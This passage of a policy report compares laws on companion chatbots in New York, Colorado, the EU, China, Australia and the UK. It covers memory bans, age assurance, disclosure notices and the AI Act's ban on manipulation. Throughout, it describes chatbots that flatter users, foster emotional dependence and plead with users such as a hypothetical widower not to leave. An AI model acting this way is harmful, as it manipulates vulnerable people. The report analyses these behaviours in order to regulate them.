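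Other items cover much of ordinary conversation. The law does not define flattery, so "Great question!" might count. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called it the strongest law of its kind in the country. Both may be right, since the law's breadth makes it strong but also hard to apply.

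More seriously, New York's memory ban could cause a chatbot to miss a crisis, because dangerous conversations often build up over days or weeks. If the chatbot cannot use what a teenager said yesterday about wanting to die, it may treat today's message as an isolated remark. Colorado's law, by contrast, requires further steps when signs of crisis recur. A provider could argue that New York's ban applies only to the chatbot's replies and not to a separate safety system, but the text doesn't make that distinction.

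The only exemptions are for (1) customer service, (2) tools for efficiency, research or technical help, and (3) internal business use. The first two apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill covered homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final text has no exemption for education, so it would probably cover Pip, the friendly maths tutor, even if Pip stopped asking about feelings. If covered, Pip could no longer remember that a pupil had panicked before her last test, and calling itself her tutor might amount to claiming a professional relationship.

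The law also affects adults. It defines a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows to be under 18, but it also requires the provider to use an approved method to determine that a user is not a minor before offering the banned features. A company that does not want to check ages would have to remove those features for everyone in New York.

Only the attorney general can enforce S9051B. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations, order refunds, damages and the surrender of profits, and impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If a provider had trained its main model on such data, losing the model could cost far more than a fine.

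### Colorado's draft rules

Because Colorado's act is less specific than New York's, much depends on how the state interprets it. On 11 August 2026, the attorney general published draft regulations, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), which list the facts the department would consider in deciding whether a provider had complied.

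To decide whether a chatbot simulates emotional companionship, the department would look at whether it has a name, an avatar or a backstory, whether it remembers past conversations, and whether its developers promoted sycophancy or failed to deal with it. The last factor is unusual because it depends on how a company trained its model. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic April 2025 update is an example of relevant evidence.

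The draft also specifies what "reasonable measures" involve. A provider should regularly test its chatbot in realistic scenarios with minors, and test again after updating the model. The tests should check whether the chatbot claims to be the child's most important relationship, encourages secrecy, or uses guilt or loneliness to keep the child talking. For the separate duty to take "technically feasible" measures against sexual content, the department could consider whether the provider should have redesigned the product or not released it. This partly answers the parents' complaint, but a company that tests diligently can still have a defence when a safeguard fails.

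Three other provisions would change what children see:

- Memory would be off by default for minors, as would the use of their data for training. A minor or a parent could turn either on, which New York's ban on using older personal information does not allow.
- The limits on rewards would extend to badges, leaderboards and login streaks that encourage longer or more frequent use.
- Providers would need controls to prevent misleading profile names such as "therapist" or "lawyer". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains that the aim is to separate false claims from role-play and fiction.

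Colorado's draft would also make companies' annual reports more useful. California requires providers to count crisis referrals, starting with reports due from July 2027, but that count is hard to interpret on its own. A high number could mean that many users were suicidal or that the filter mistakenly flagged song lyrics. Colorado would add the total number of conversations and a measure of how accurate the referrals were.

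Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department's revised draft, issued on 6 October, kept the start date of 1 January 2027, and the rules were still not final at the hearing on 26 October. The department said that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this promise would not bind the attorney general later. The act itself applies from 1 January regardless of the rules.

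### Finding out who is a child

Every limit for minors depends on how much a provider has to know about its users' ages. SB 243 protects only users the provider knows are minors. Most other states also protect users the provider has reason to believe are minors. Colorado requires a provider to estimate age by commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods, and Georgia requires this where the product's risk of sexual content justifies it. S9051B requires a provider to determine users' ages before giving anyone the restricted features.

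The simplest method is to ask for a date of birth, which a 12-year-old can invent. Colorado's draft would not let providers rely on that alone. It accepts several stronger methods:

- comparing a government identity document with a live photo
- estimating age from the history attached to a verified email address
- using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets someone prove that she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday.

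Providers would also have to use any age signal that an app store or device sends them, unless other evidence contradicts it.

No method of estimating age is perfect, and even a low error rate affects many people on a large service. If 100,000 of a chatbot's million users are minors, a method that correctly identifies 90% of minors and mistakes 5% of adults for minors will miss 10,000 children and flag 45,000 adults. Colorado's draft would not let a provider treat someone as an adult based on an inconclusive result. Many adults would have to give more proof of their age or accept a child's version of the product.

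The main privacy objection is that protecting some users requires checking all of them. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes partly because they feel anonymous, and an identity check links those conversations to a name. The records can also leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age.

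Estimating age from behaviour avoids the need for an identity document but involves closer surveillance. Under Colorado's draft, providers are to watch for signs such as repeated talk of school grades, or a user who always plays the child in parent–child scenes. A company would have to analyse intimate conversations for a purpose unrelated to answering them.

Legislators have tried to limit how much privacy users lose when they prove their age. S9051B requires providers to offer more than one way to do this, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. Providers may use the information only to determine age and must normally delete it immediately afterwards. Colorado's draft has similar limits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado ADM Chatbot Comment Letter* (2026) asked the state to keep its methods flexible and compatible with other systems,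 which would help users avoid a new check for every app. These measures reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it, because even a zero-knowledge proof requires someone to have verified the person's age first.

### Do "this is an AI" notices work?

Notices are the duty that all 12 states impose, but there is little evidence that they change what users do. The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not make the chatbot less persuasive. That study tested one label in a political discussion, so it is only indirect evidence about a reminder that appears during a long relationship with a chatbot.

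The public health researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that repeated reminders could even do harm. They point out that people who seek out a companion usually know it is not human, and that an isolated person may find it painful to be reminded that the one who listens to them isn't real. They say this risk needs research, and nobody has established how often it happens.

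The usual notice that a chatbot is "not human" does not contradict the delusion that it is sentient. People who believe this, as the users in Moore's chat logs seemed to, already accept that the chatbot is an AI. New York's ban on deceiving minors about a chatbot's lack of sentience comes closer to addressing the delusion.

Timing weakens the notices further. Character.AI's average active user spends two hours a day on the service and so would not see a reminder that is due only after three hours. Colorado's draft would at least prevent the timer from resetting when a user paused or opened a new chat. For minors, it would require a notice that stays on the screen throughout, in type as large as the largest other text, although people may soon stop noticing a message that never changes.

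Notices still help when a chatbot could pass for a person, or when its users are young children who may not understand what they are talking to. California's reminder to take a break may work differently from the statement that accompanies it, because the reminder suggests something to do. A provider could test this by randomly varying the two messages and comparing how long people stay. Colorado's draft would encourage such tests for voice-only products by making them a factor in judging whether the provider repeats its notice often enough.

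### The GUARD Act and federal override

Congress could replace much of this state law with a single national rule. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors. In its original form, it would also require providers to verify the age of every chatbot user and remind users every 30 minutes that they are talking to an AI. Companies whose chatbots solicited sexual conduct from minors or encouraged suicide would face criminal fines of up to $100,000.

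The bill, which Congress has not passed, defines companions as chatbots that their makers designed to simulate friendship, companionship or therapeutic conversation. Providers of general assistants would therefore argue that the ban does not apply to them, but their adult users would still have to prove their age.

Other federal efforts aim to stop states from regulating AI. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but normally only through a statute or a valid federal regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also authorised several agencies to issue guidance on pre-emption, as Perkins Coie notes.

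The order does not repeal any state law. It calls for a national AI statute and says the proposal should leave state child-safety laws in place. If Congress followed that plan, New York's feature ban would probably survive because it protects minors. Duties that Colorado and other states impose to protect adults, such as daily notices and crisis protocols, would be at greater risk of being overridden. State laws also face free-speech challenges, regardless of what Congress does.

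So far the president's warnings have not deterred the states. When Hochul signed S9051B, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI. Gluck expected other state legislatures to consider New York's and California's approaches as models when they reconvene in 2027.

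## How do the EU, China, Australia and the UK regulate simulated relationships?

Of the four jurisdictions, only China has rules in force that address emotional dependence in adults as well as children. The EU has proposed limits on chatbot design that resemble New York's, but they would protect only minors. Australia focuses on keeping sexual, violent and self-harm material away from children. The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover some chatbots.

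### The EU's proposed KIDS Act

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, although its general laws on AI, online platforms and data protection might apply to them. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, a draft law to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems.

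The Act is still a proposal that needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*), and they may change it. *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports fines of up to 6%, presumably of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which is the base for fines under the EU's Digital Services Act.

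Article 14, which contains the main rules on chatbots, applies to "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, concludes that these definitions can cover both dedicated companions and general-purpose assistants. It is hard to predict where the border between the two categories will fall, but both carry the same duties, so whether minors can access a chatbot matters more than its category. In the Euronews opinion piece *The EU Kids Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that companies could face new obligations even if they don't aim their services at children.

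Providers would have five main duties:

- **Design:** They must avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- **Memory:** By default, a chatbot may not use information from a minor's earlier interactions in later conversations, except where safety requires it.
- **Risk assessment:** Providers must assess the risks before launch and keep monitoring them afterwards. Micro and small enterprises do not have to do the later monitoring.
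- **Embedded chatbots:** A social network, video-sharing service or game may not switch on a chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Opting out must be easy.
- **Parental control:** Parents must be able to enable and control access for children under 13.

Stanciuc's article describes the Act as switching off chatbots for minors. That fits the rule on embedded chatbots, but the Act would not generally prohibit a teenager from opening ChatGPT.

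The age limits are stricter for social media. The Act would bar children under 13 from holding accounts on the social networks and video-sharing services it restricts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use a limited account set up by a parent for up to an hour a day, and from 15 they could open their own. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) asks why a child too young for a social media account could still use an AI companion with a parent's permission. She accepts that there may be good reasons for this but wants the Commission to support them with evidence.

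Her figures cast some doubt on relying on parents. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among those aged 11 and 12, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while parents put the figure at 26%. In the same age group, 16% regularly used AI companions, and 14% of those who used generative AI confided in it. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with these tools.

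Providers of chatbots and AI assistants would also have to use age assurance to recognise minors, according to a senior EU official quoted in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. This could include inferring age from a user's behaviour or bank card details, whereas social networks would have to verify the age of anyone opening a new account. Age assurance intrudes less at sign-up than verification but would leave more teenagers on the adult version.

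### When does attachment become dependence?

Article 14 regulates how a chatbot interacts as well as what it says, so it could apply even if no single message is harmful. But it does not forbid comfort or affection as such, so providers would have to work out which kinds of attachment are dangerous.

Under Article 14, a provider could argue that its chatbot is friendly but unlikely to create dependence. Politicians have described the rule more simply. Euractiv reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors.

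Suppose a 14-year-old tells a companion chatbot about her day, feels better and starts returning every evening. Roeingh places the grey area where regular use turns into reliance, for example because the chatbot acts upset when she leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws her away from other people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

In *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that dependent users may keep using an AI even when they know it harms their mental health. A child may not recognise the harm. Asking children whether they use a chatbot too much is not enough either. In the French survey, 59% of companion users said they spent more time on companions than they would like, but so did 45% of general assistant users. Galissaire cautions that this feeling is not a diagnosis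 of addiction.

The word "likely" would make the law easier to enforce, because a regulator could act on a design without proving that a particular child had become dependent. But it leaves unclear how a provider should measure the risk. A provider could compare warmer and colder versions of its chatbot, as Kirk's team did. However, that trial's participants were adults, and it would be hard to justify deliberately testing which version makes children dependent.

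Providers would therefore have to base much of their pre-launch assessment on adults or simulated conversations, and rely on monitoring after launch to learn how their chatbots affect children. This makes the exemption for small companies a serious weakness, because a company with few employees can attract many users to a companion app, and dependence may take months to appear.

Roeingh identifies another possible gap in Article 14, which does not expressly address training, even though training can make a model agreeable and empathic. The omission may matter less than it appears, because the article covers the system's behaviour, whatever its cause. A provider whose training made a chatbot clingy would still have to correct that behaviour. But examining the training would give regulators better evidence of what the provider had optimised for, a point reflected in Colorado's draft rules.

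The proposed legal standard is reasonable but not yet a workable test. Lawmakers or regulators would need to add measurable warning signs, such as how a chatbot responds when a user says goodbye and whether children repeatedly fail to cut down their use.

### The memory problem

Memory makes a companion chatbot feel like someone who knows the user. If it asks a child how yesterday's argument ended, the child has a reason to come back and tell it. According to Roeingh, Recital 32 in the KIDS Act's explanatory introduction also warns that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

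But New York's memory ban could cause a chatbot to miss a crisis. The KIDS Act handles this risk better because it would let a chatbot use earlier conversations when necessary for safety. If a boy says on Monday that he wants to die and asks on Tuesday how many tablets are in a packet, the chatbot could take Monday's message into account.

The safety exception works only if the provider keeps some record before it knows that a child is in danger. At its broadest, that record would include every conversation, in case it later proved relevant. A provider could also claim that remembering a girl's friends, fears and favourite songs helps it notice changes in her mood. The exception would then allow most of the memory that the rule was meant to remove.

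One solution is to separate the two uses. The chatbot would start each conversation without personal details, while a safety system kept a short-lived record of warning signs. On Tuesday, the safety system could recognise the increased risk and trigger a stronger response, such as refusing to give information about doses and bringing in a trained person. The chatbot could not use Monday's conversation to build a closer relationship. This would still involve monitoring children, and false alarms could expose something they had said in confidence, so the law should limit what the system stores, how long it keeps it and who can see it.

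Many apps let people continue one conversation for months. If the provider treats the whole thread as a single conversation, the memory rule's ban on using earlier conversations does little. New York deals with this by restricting personal information that is more than 12 hours old. The words "by default" could also weaken the rule, because a setting that a 13-year-old can turn back on protects him less than one that requires an adult's agreement.

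The proposal's memory rule could also make a software tutor worse, if the tutor counts as a general conversational chatbot. A tutor may need to know that a pupil struggled with fractions last week, even if it has no reason to remember that her parents were arguing. The safety exception would not cover her trouble with fractions. An exception for a record of skills would solve this problem without letting the software remember a child's private life.

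### China protects adults, at a cost to privacy

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on human-like interactive AI services in December 2025. The regulator and four other agencies issued the final version in April 2026 as the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July.

The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate human personality, thinking and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude services for customer support, question answering, work assistance and education unless those services involve such interaction. A general assistant may therefore be covered if it keeps up an emotional relationship with its users.

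The draft prohibited providers from designing products to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also prohibited them from using emotional traps or misleading information to push people into unreasonable decisions. This second prohibition fits the case of a companion urging someone to resign from her job better than most of the American rules do.

Under the draft, a provider also had to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene when it found extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, it had to remind the user to take a break. If a user said they were going to attempt suicide, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users needed a security assessment.

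The final measures keep the focus on emotional dependence and apply to adults. They add a stricter rule for minors, which bars providers from offering them virtual relatives, virtual partners or similar intimate relationships. This ban is easier to apply than the EU's test of whether a design is likely to create dependence, because a regulator can see that an app offers a virtual girlfriend. The ban does less about an assistant that never claims to have a relationship with a child but becomes the child's only confidant.

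Xin and colleagues argue for including adults, although their study is about American law. Traditional internet regulation assumes that people can protect themselves once a company tells them the relevant facts. In their view, repeated emotional interaction gradually weakens this ability, and the law should require safeguards during use instead of relying on a single disclosure. The experiments on AI labels support their point about disclosure. There is less evidence that companions generally leave adults unable to decide for themselves.

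This kind of protection requires surveillance, because to judge whether users are becoming dependent, a provider has to analyse what they say about their moods and relationships, even when they haven't asked for help. The draft told providers to protect privacy while doing this, but Chinese authorities can require companies to hand over data. The Chinese rules also control political content, so a system that monitors conversations for distress may operate alongside one that monitors them for forbidden opinions.

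### Australia controls what children can see

Australia's rules for AI companion chatbots took effect on 9 March 2026. They are part of broader industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered in September 2025. The industry drafts these codes, but they are binding once registered, and companies that don't comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

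The codes cover material unsuitable for children, including pornography, extreme violence and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Providers must assess whether their chatbots could produce it. If the risk is high enough, they must check users' ages or stop the chatbot from giving such material to children. The duty depends largely on what the system can generate, so it can apply to general assistants as well as companions.

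Fraser and colleagues divide chatbot rules into three groups: "locks and blocks" that restrict access and content, measures against unhealthy relationships, and ways of holding providers accountable. They consider Australia strong on access and accountability but weaker on relationships. They call OpenAI's own policies world-leading on unhealthy relationships but find little transparency or accountability in them. A company can also change its own policies when it chooses.

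The Australian code could stop a companion chatbot from sending a 14-year-old sexual messages, yet still allow it to tell her every night that nobody else understands her as well as it does. Fraser and colleagues want to add an open-ended duty of care, which would require providers to respond to harms that a list of banned content does not cover. It would adapt better to new designs, but a company would find it harder to know in advance whether it had done enough.

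The Commissioner took her best-known action against companion providers before these codes took effect. In October 2025 she sent legal notices to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, requiring them to explain how they protected children from sexual and self-harm material. Companies that did not answer risked fines of up to A$825,000 a day. She issued the notices under separate reporting powers, which let her demand information that outside researchers usually can't obtain. The notices were not findings that any of the four companies had broken the law.

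### The gap in the UK's Online Safety Act

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, mainly to deal with social media and search engines. It covers a chatbot in three situations, according to guidance from Ofcom, the regulator:

- Users can share what it produces, or characters they have made, with other users.
- It searches several websites or databases to answer questions.
- It can generate pornography.

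The UK's Online Safety Act covers Character.AI's features for publishing characters that other users can talk to, and ChatGPT when it searches the web. A companion app can fall outside the Act if the company makes the character and the app has no web search or pornography, even if users talk to it for hours about suicide. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* places such products in a grey area under both the British Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

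Services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. These duties barely address chatbots that make it hard for users to leave.

In February 2026 the UK government announced that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. It sought a power to do this through later regulations, so providers would have no new duties until those regulations were made. Even then, the duties would not cover most harms from simulated relationships, since encouraging a teenager to depend on a chatbot is not illegal content.

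The UK government has since proposed requiring chatbots to keep children away from features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction" and to use effective age checks, according to the law firm CMS. Teenagers could still use mainstream assistants. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that wider measures were still to come and that the government was considering concerns about other services, such as therapy apps.

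Critics object that the proposal could miss general companion apps where users create their own intimate characters. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation* objects more broadly that the main risk is AI confidants rather than AI lovers. Its author and a colleague screened 1,279 British teenagers aged 13 to 18 in 2025 and found that about 79% had used what the survey counted as an AI companion. Without saying anything sexual, a chatbot can tell a lonely teenager that no one else will understand them, and general assistants can do this too.

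### How the four approaches compare

| Rules | Are adults protected? | Design or content? | Are general assistants covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act (proposal) | No | Mainly design | Yes, if minors can access them and they meet a definition |
| China's measures (in force) | Yes | Both | Only if they provide continuing emotional interaction |
| Australia's codes (in force) | Very little | Mainly content and access | Yes, where they could give children restricted material |
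| UK Online Safety Act (in force) | Yes, mainly from illegal content | Mainly content | Partly, through search, sharing or pornography |

The differences are largest for adults, such as the widower who talks to a companion for two hours every night. In China, his provider has duties concerning his dependence on the service. The KIDS Act would not help him, and neither Australia's codes nor the UK's Online Safety Act would normally apply to affectionate, lawful messages that keep him talking. In the EU, he would have to rely on more general laws, including the AI Act's ban on some forms of manipulation. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the AI Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependence "feeble".

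Children arguably should get more protection than adults. The European Parliament (2025) described minors as more vulnerable to AI companions and chatbots because their cognitive abilities are still developing. Adults also have a stronger claim to choose a relationship that others consider unwise. But age is a poor guide to who is lonely, bereaved or suicidal, and some protections do not restrict an adult's choice. For example, a rule against companions pressuring users to stay after they say goodbye would still let a widower talk for as long as he liked.

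The KIDS Act would cover general assistants more clearly than China's measures do, and most of the people in Kirk's survey who sought company from AI used general assistants. A law that combined the Act's coverage of assistants with China's protection of adults would reach most of the people at risk. But if it also copied China's duty to assess emotions, it would require monitoring hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations. Limiting what chatbots may do, such as by barring them from pleading with users not to leave, avoids much of that monitoring because a regulator can test compliance without reading anyone's private messages.

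## Where do chatbots fall under the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act?

An adult in the EU who comes to depend on a companion chatbot has to rely on general laws for protection. The AI Act bans manipulative AI only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that carry, store or find other people's information, and it requires the largest of these services to assess their effects on society. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT to that group as a search engine. Most dedicated companion apps remain outside the group, and it is unclear how far the decision covers ChatGPT's ordinary conversations.

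### What the ban on manipulation requires

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices and has applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulative techniques, whoever the victim is. Article 5(1)(b) deals with exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Under either ban, an authority has to establish three things about a system that a company sells or uses in the EU:

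1. The system uses a prohibited technique or exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities.
2. This materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to.
3. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets each element of the AI Act's bans. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission favours a narrow reading, partly because these bans carry the Act's highest fines. The bans apply to general assistants as well as specialised products.

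The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice, matter little for a text chatbot. A purposefully manipulative technique is one aimed at influencing people in a way that undermines their free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or a psychological weakness. In the Commission's view, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody intended it to be, so the ban can still apply when a model has learned manipulation from its training data or because manipulative replies earned better ratings.

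The AI Act's ban on manipulation can apply even when people notice the influence but cannot resist it. The Commission therefore does not require the secrecy or bad intent that some philosophers consider essential to manipulation. It excuses incidental manipulation if the provider took suitable precautions. It is similarly lenient about a chatbot's factual errors when the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive fields such as health, education and elections.

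The Commission's examples of exploiting vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) include a therapy chatbot that steers people with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products, and a chatbot that detects migrants' discontent and pushes them towards violent extremism. Extreme poverty counts as a specific economic situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can experience it, so a regulator who wants to protect a lonely adult has to use Article 5(1)(a).

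**Distortion.** The influence must substantially reduce a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission counts effects on opinions and beliefs as distortion. Authorities would normally consider the average member of the affected group, as they do in consumer law, but they can examine one person's case when the manipulation is highly personalised. They can act before the effect occurs if the evidence shows that the system is capable of causing it. Article 5(1)(b) omits the informed-decision requirement because the groups it protects may be less able to make such decisions.

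The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and respectful of a person's ability to weigh the information and choose. The chatbots in the political experiments only partly fit this description. They appealed to reason with facts and evidence, but the more persuasive ones were less accurate.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission would consider how severe and lasting the harm is, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The provider does not have to intend harm for the ban to apply. In one example, a wellness chatbot meant to make users healthier urges them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some of them could be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack.

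Two of the Commission's examples are companion apps that imitate human emotion and hold their users' attention. One may be illegal because it makes people emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour that could end in suicide or violence. The other is legal because, although it makes people more engaged, it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Since the designs sound much alike, a company can learn from the examples that the outcome matters, but not how to predict it.

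### A plea to a lonely adult

A widower might talk to a companion chatbot for two hours every night. When he says goodbye, it might say it needs him and beg him not to go.

| Element | The regulator's case | The provider's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | The plea exploits guilt and loneliness | The model picked up the line by itself, and the company tested for such replies and reduced them |
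| Material distortion | He stays when he had decided to leave | He knows it is software and can close the app |
| Significant harm | He loses sleep and stops seeing friends | He is grieving, which could explain both |

The technique is the easiest element to prove. A regulator can say goodbye to the app a few hundred times and count how often it pleads with the user to stay, as researchers have done with six companion apps. If the pleas are common and the company did nothing about them, it would struggle to argue that they are incidental.

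Distortion is harder to prove. In the experiment on goodbyes, a plea kept people 26 seconds longer than a plain farewell did. That is a change in behaviour, but the Commission doesn't count minor influence as distortion. The regulator would have to show a pattern, such as a user who tries to leave at midnight most nights and is still there at two.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. No single evening with the app harms the widower much, and his bereavement could explain his poor sleep and lost friendships. The best trial of warm and cold chatbots found no difference in users' emotional or social health after four weeks. The European Commission also says that providers are not responsible for external events they could not foresee, such as a user becoming depressed for personal reasons unknown to the provider. That defence would be weaker here because the widower has told the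 app about his wife's death and the app has stored this information.

The words "reasonably likely" mean the regulator has to prove only that the design was likely to cause someone serious harm and that the company could have foreseen it, not that the app made this man ill. The most useful evidence would probably be the company's records of how many users repeatedly try to leave, how late they stay and what they say about their health. A case about a suicidal user whom the app discouraged from seeking help would be much stronger than one about lost sleep.

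If the user were 14, the regulator could use Article 5(1)(b), which would not require it to show that the plea impaired an informed decision. The Commission recommends precaution where the risk to children is uncertain, and its examples of likely harm include a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it.

### Small effects on many people

Suppose a companion app has 10 million users in the EU, and its pleas to stay keep each of them for an extra 26 seconds a day. That adds up to about 72,000 hours a day across all users, but less than three hours a year for each one. The Commission counts the number of people affected when it judges whether harm is significant. But it also says the effect on the individual must be "material and significant in each case", so a very large number of trivial losses would not be enough.

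Political influence raises the same difficulty. A chatbot that changed the minds of 1% of voters could decide a close election, but a change of mind is not physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission mentions wider harm to society mainly as something that can accompany harm to individuals. A court could interpret harm more broadly, because Article 5(1)(a) refers to harm to a "group of persons" as well as to a person.

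In July 2026 the EU extended the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act to cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The recitals, or explanatory introduction, to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that a system is illegal if its purpose is to produce such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A regulator can check this by testing the product, without finding a victim and tracing the harm.

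The same approach could work for the pleas chatbots make when users say goodbye. Lawmakers would have to decide which replies to forbid, and the ban would miss manipulation no one had thought of. But it would be far easier to enforce than a test that requires significant harm.

### The duty to disclose an AI

Most companion chatbots and general assistants are not high-risk under the AI Act, although some educational uses are. Their providers' main duty under the Act comes from Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances (Lexology, *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*).

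The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules but not this duty, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The only related duty they gave extra time for is marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Systems that were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

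Disclosure protects people from a chatbot that passes for a human, but it does not help the widower, who has known from the start that he is talking to a chatbot. In its guidelines on Article 5, the Commission accepts that some deceptive techniques may distort behaviour despite a notice. A provider can therefore comply with the disclosure rule in Article 50 and still break the ban on manipulation in Article 5.

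### Manipulation as a risk of the model

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, the systems on which companies build chatbots. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. They can show compliance by voluntarily following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories must always examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

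The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. It emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people cannot easily detect. Signatories must test their models for this risk, decide in advance how much is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the Commission's AI Office. The code suits the case of the 1% of voters better than Article 5 does, because nobody has to identify an individual victim.

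The code still leaves out much of the influence that researchers have measured. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, far more than were used for the laptop-sized model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o after special training. The code also applies to models, but the company that builds a companion app often decides how the companion behaves. A firm that rents a model and gives it a clingy persona will usually have no duties under the code. It is also unclear whether a companion that makes lonely users dependent, one at a time, counts as a strategic attempt to influence a population.

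### Who enforces the AI Act

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna. The Commission had adopted procedures for its own cases on 20 July, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). But Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) said in July that most member states were not on track to set up their market surveillance authorities by August, and expected the process to take months or years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls supervision of the Article 5 bans "highly fragmented".

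Which regulator supervises a chatbot depends partly on who made its model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and some high-risk uses. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office supervises it. A national authority would normally supervise a small companion app that uses another company's model, and in some countries that authority may still be getting organised. So the apps most closely linked to emotional dependence may have the least prepared supervisors.

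### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The DSA requires very large online platforms and search engines to look for risks to the public before anyone proves that a particular user was harmed. A service enters this group when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the Commission designates it.

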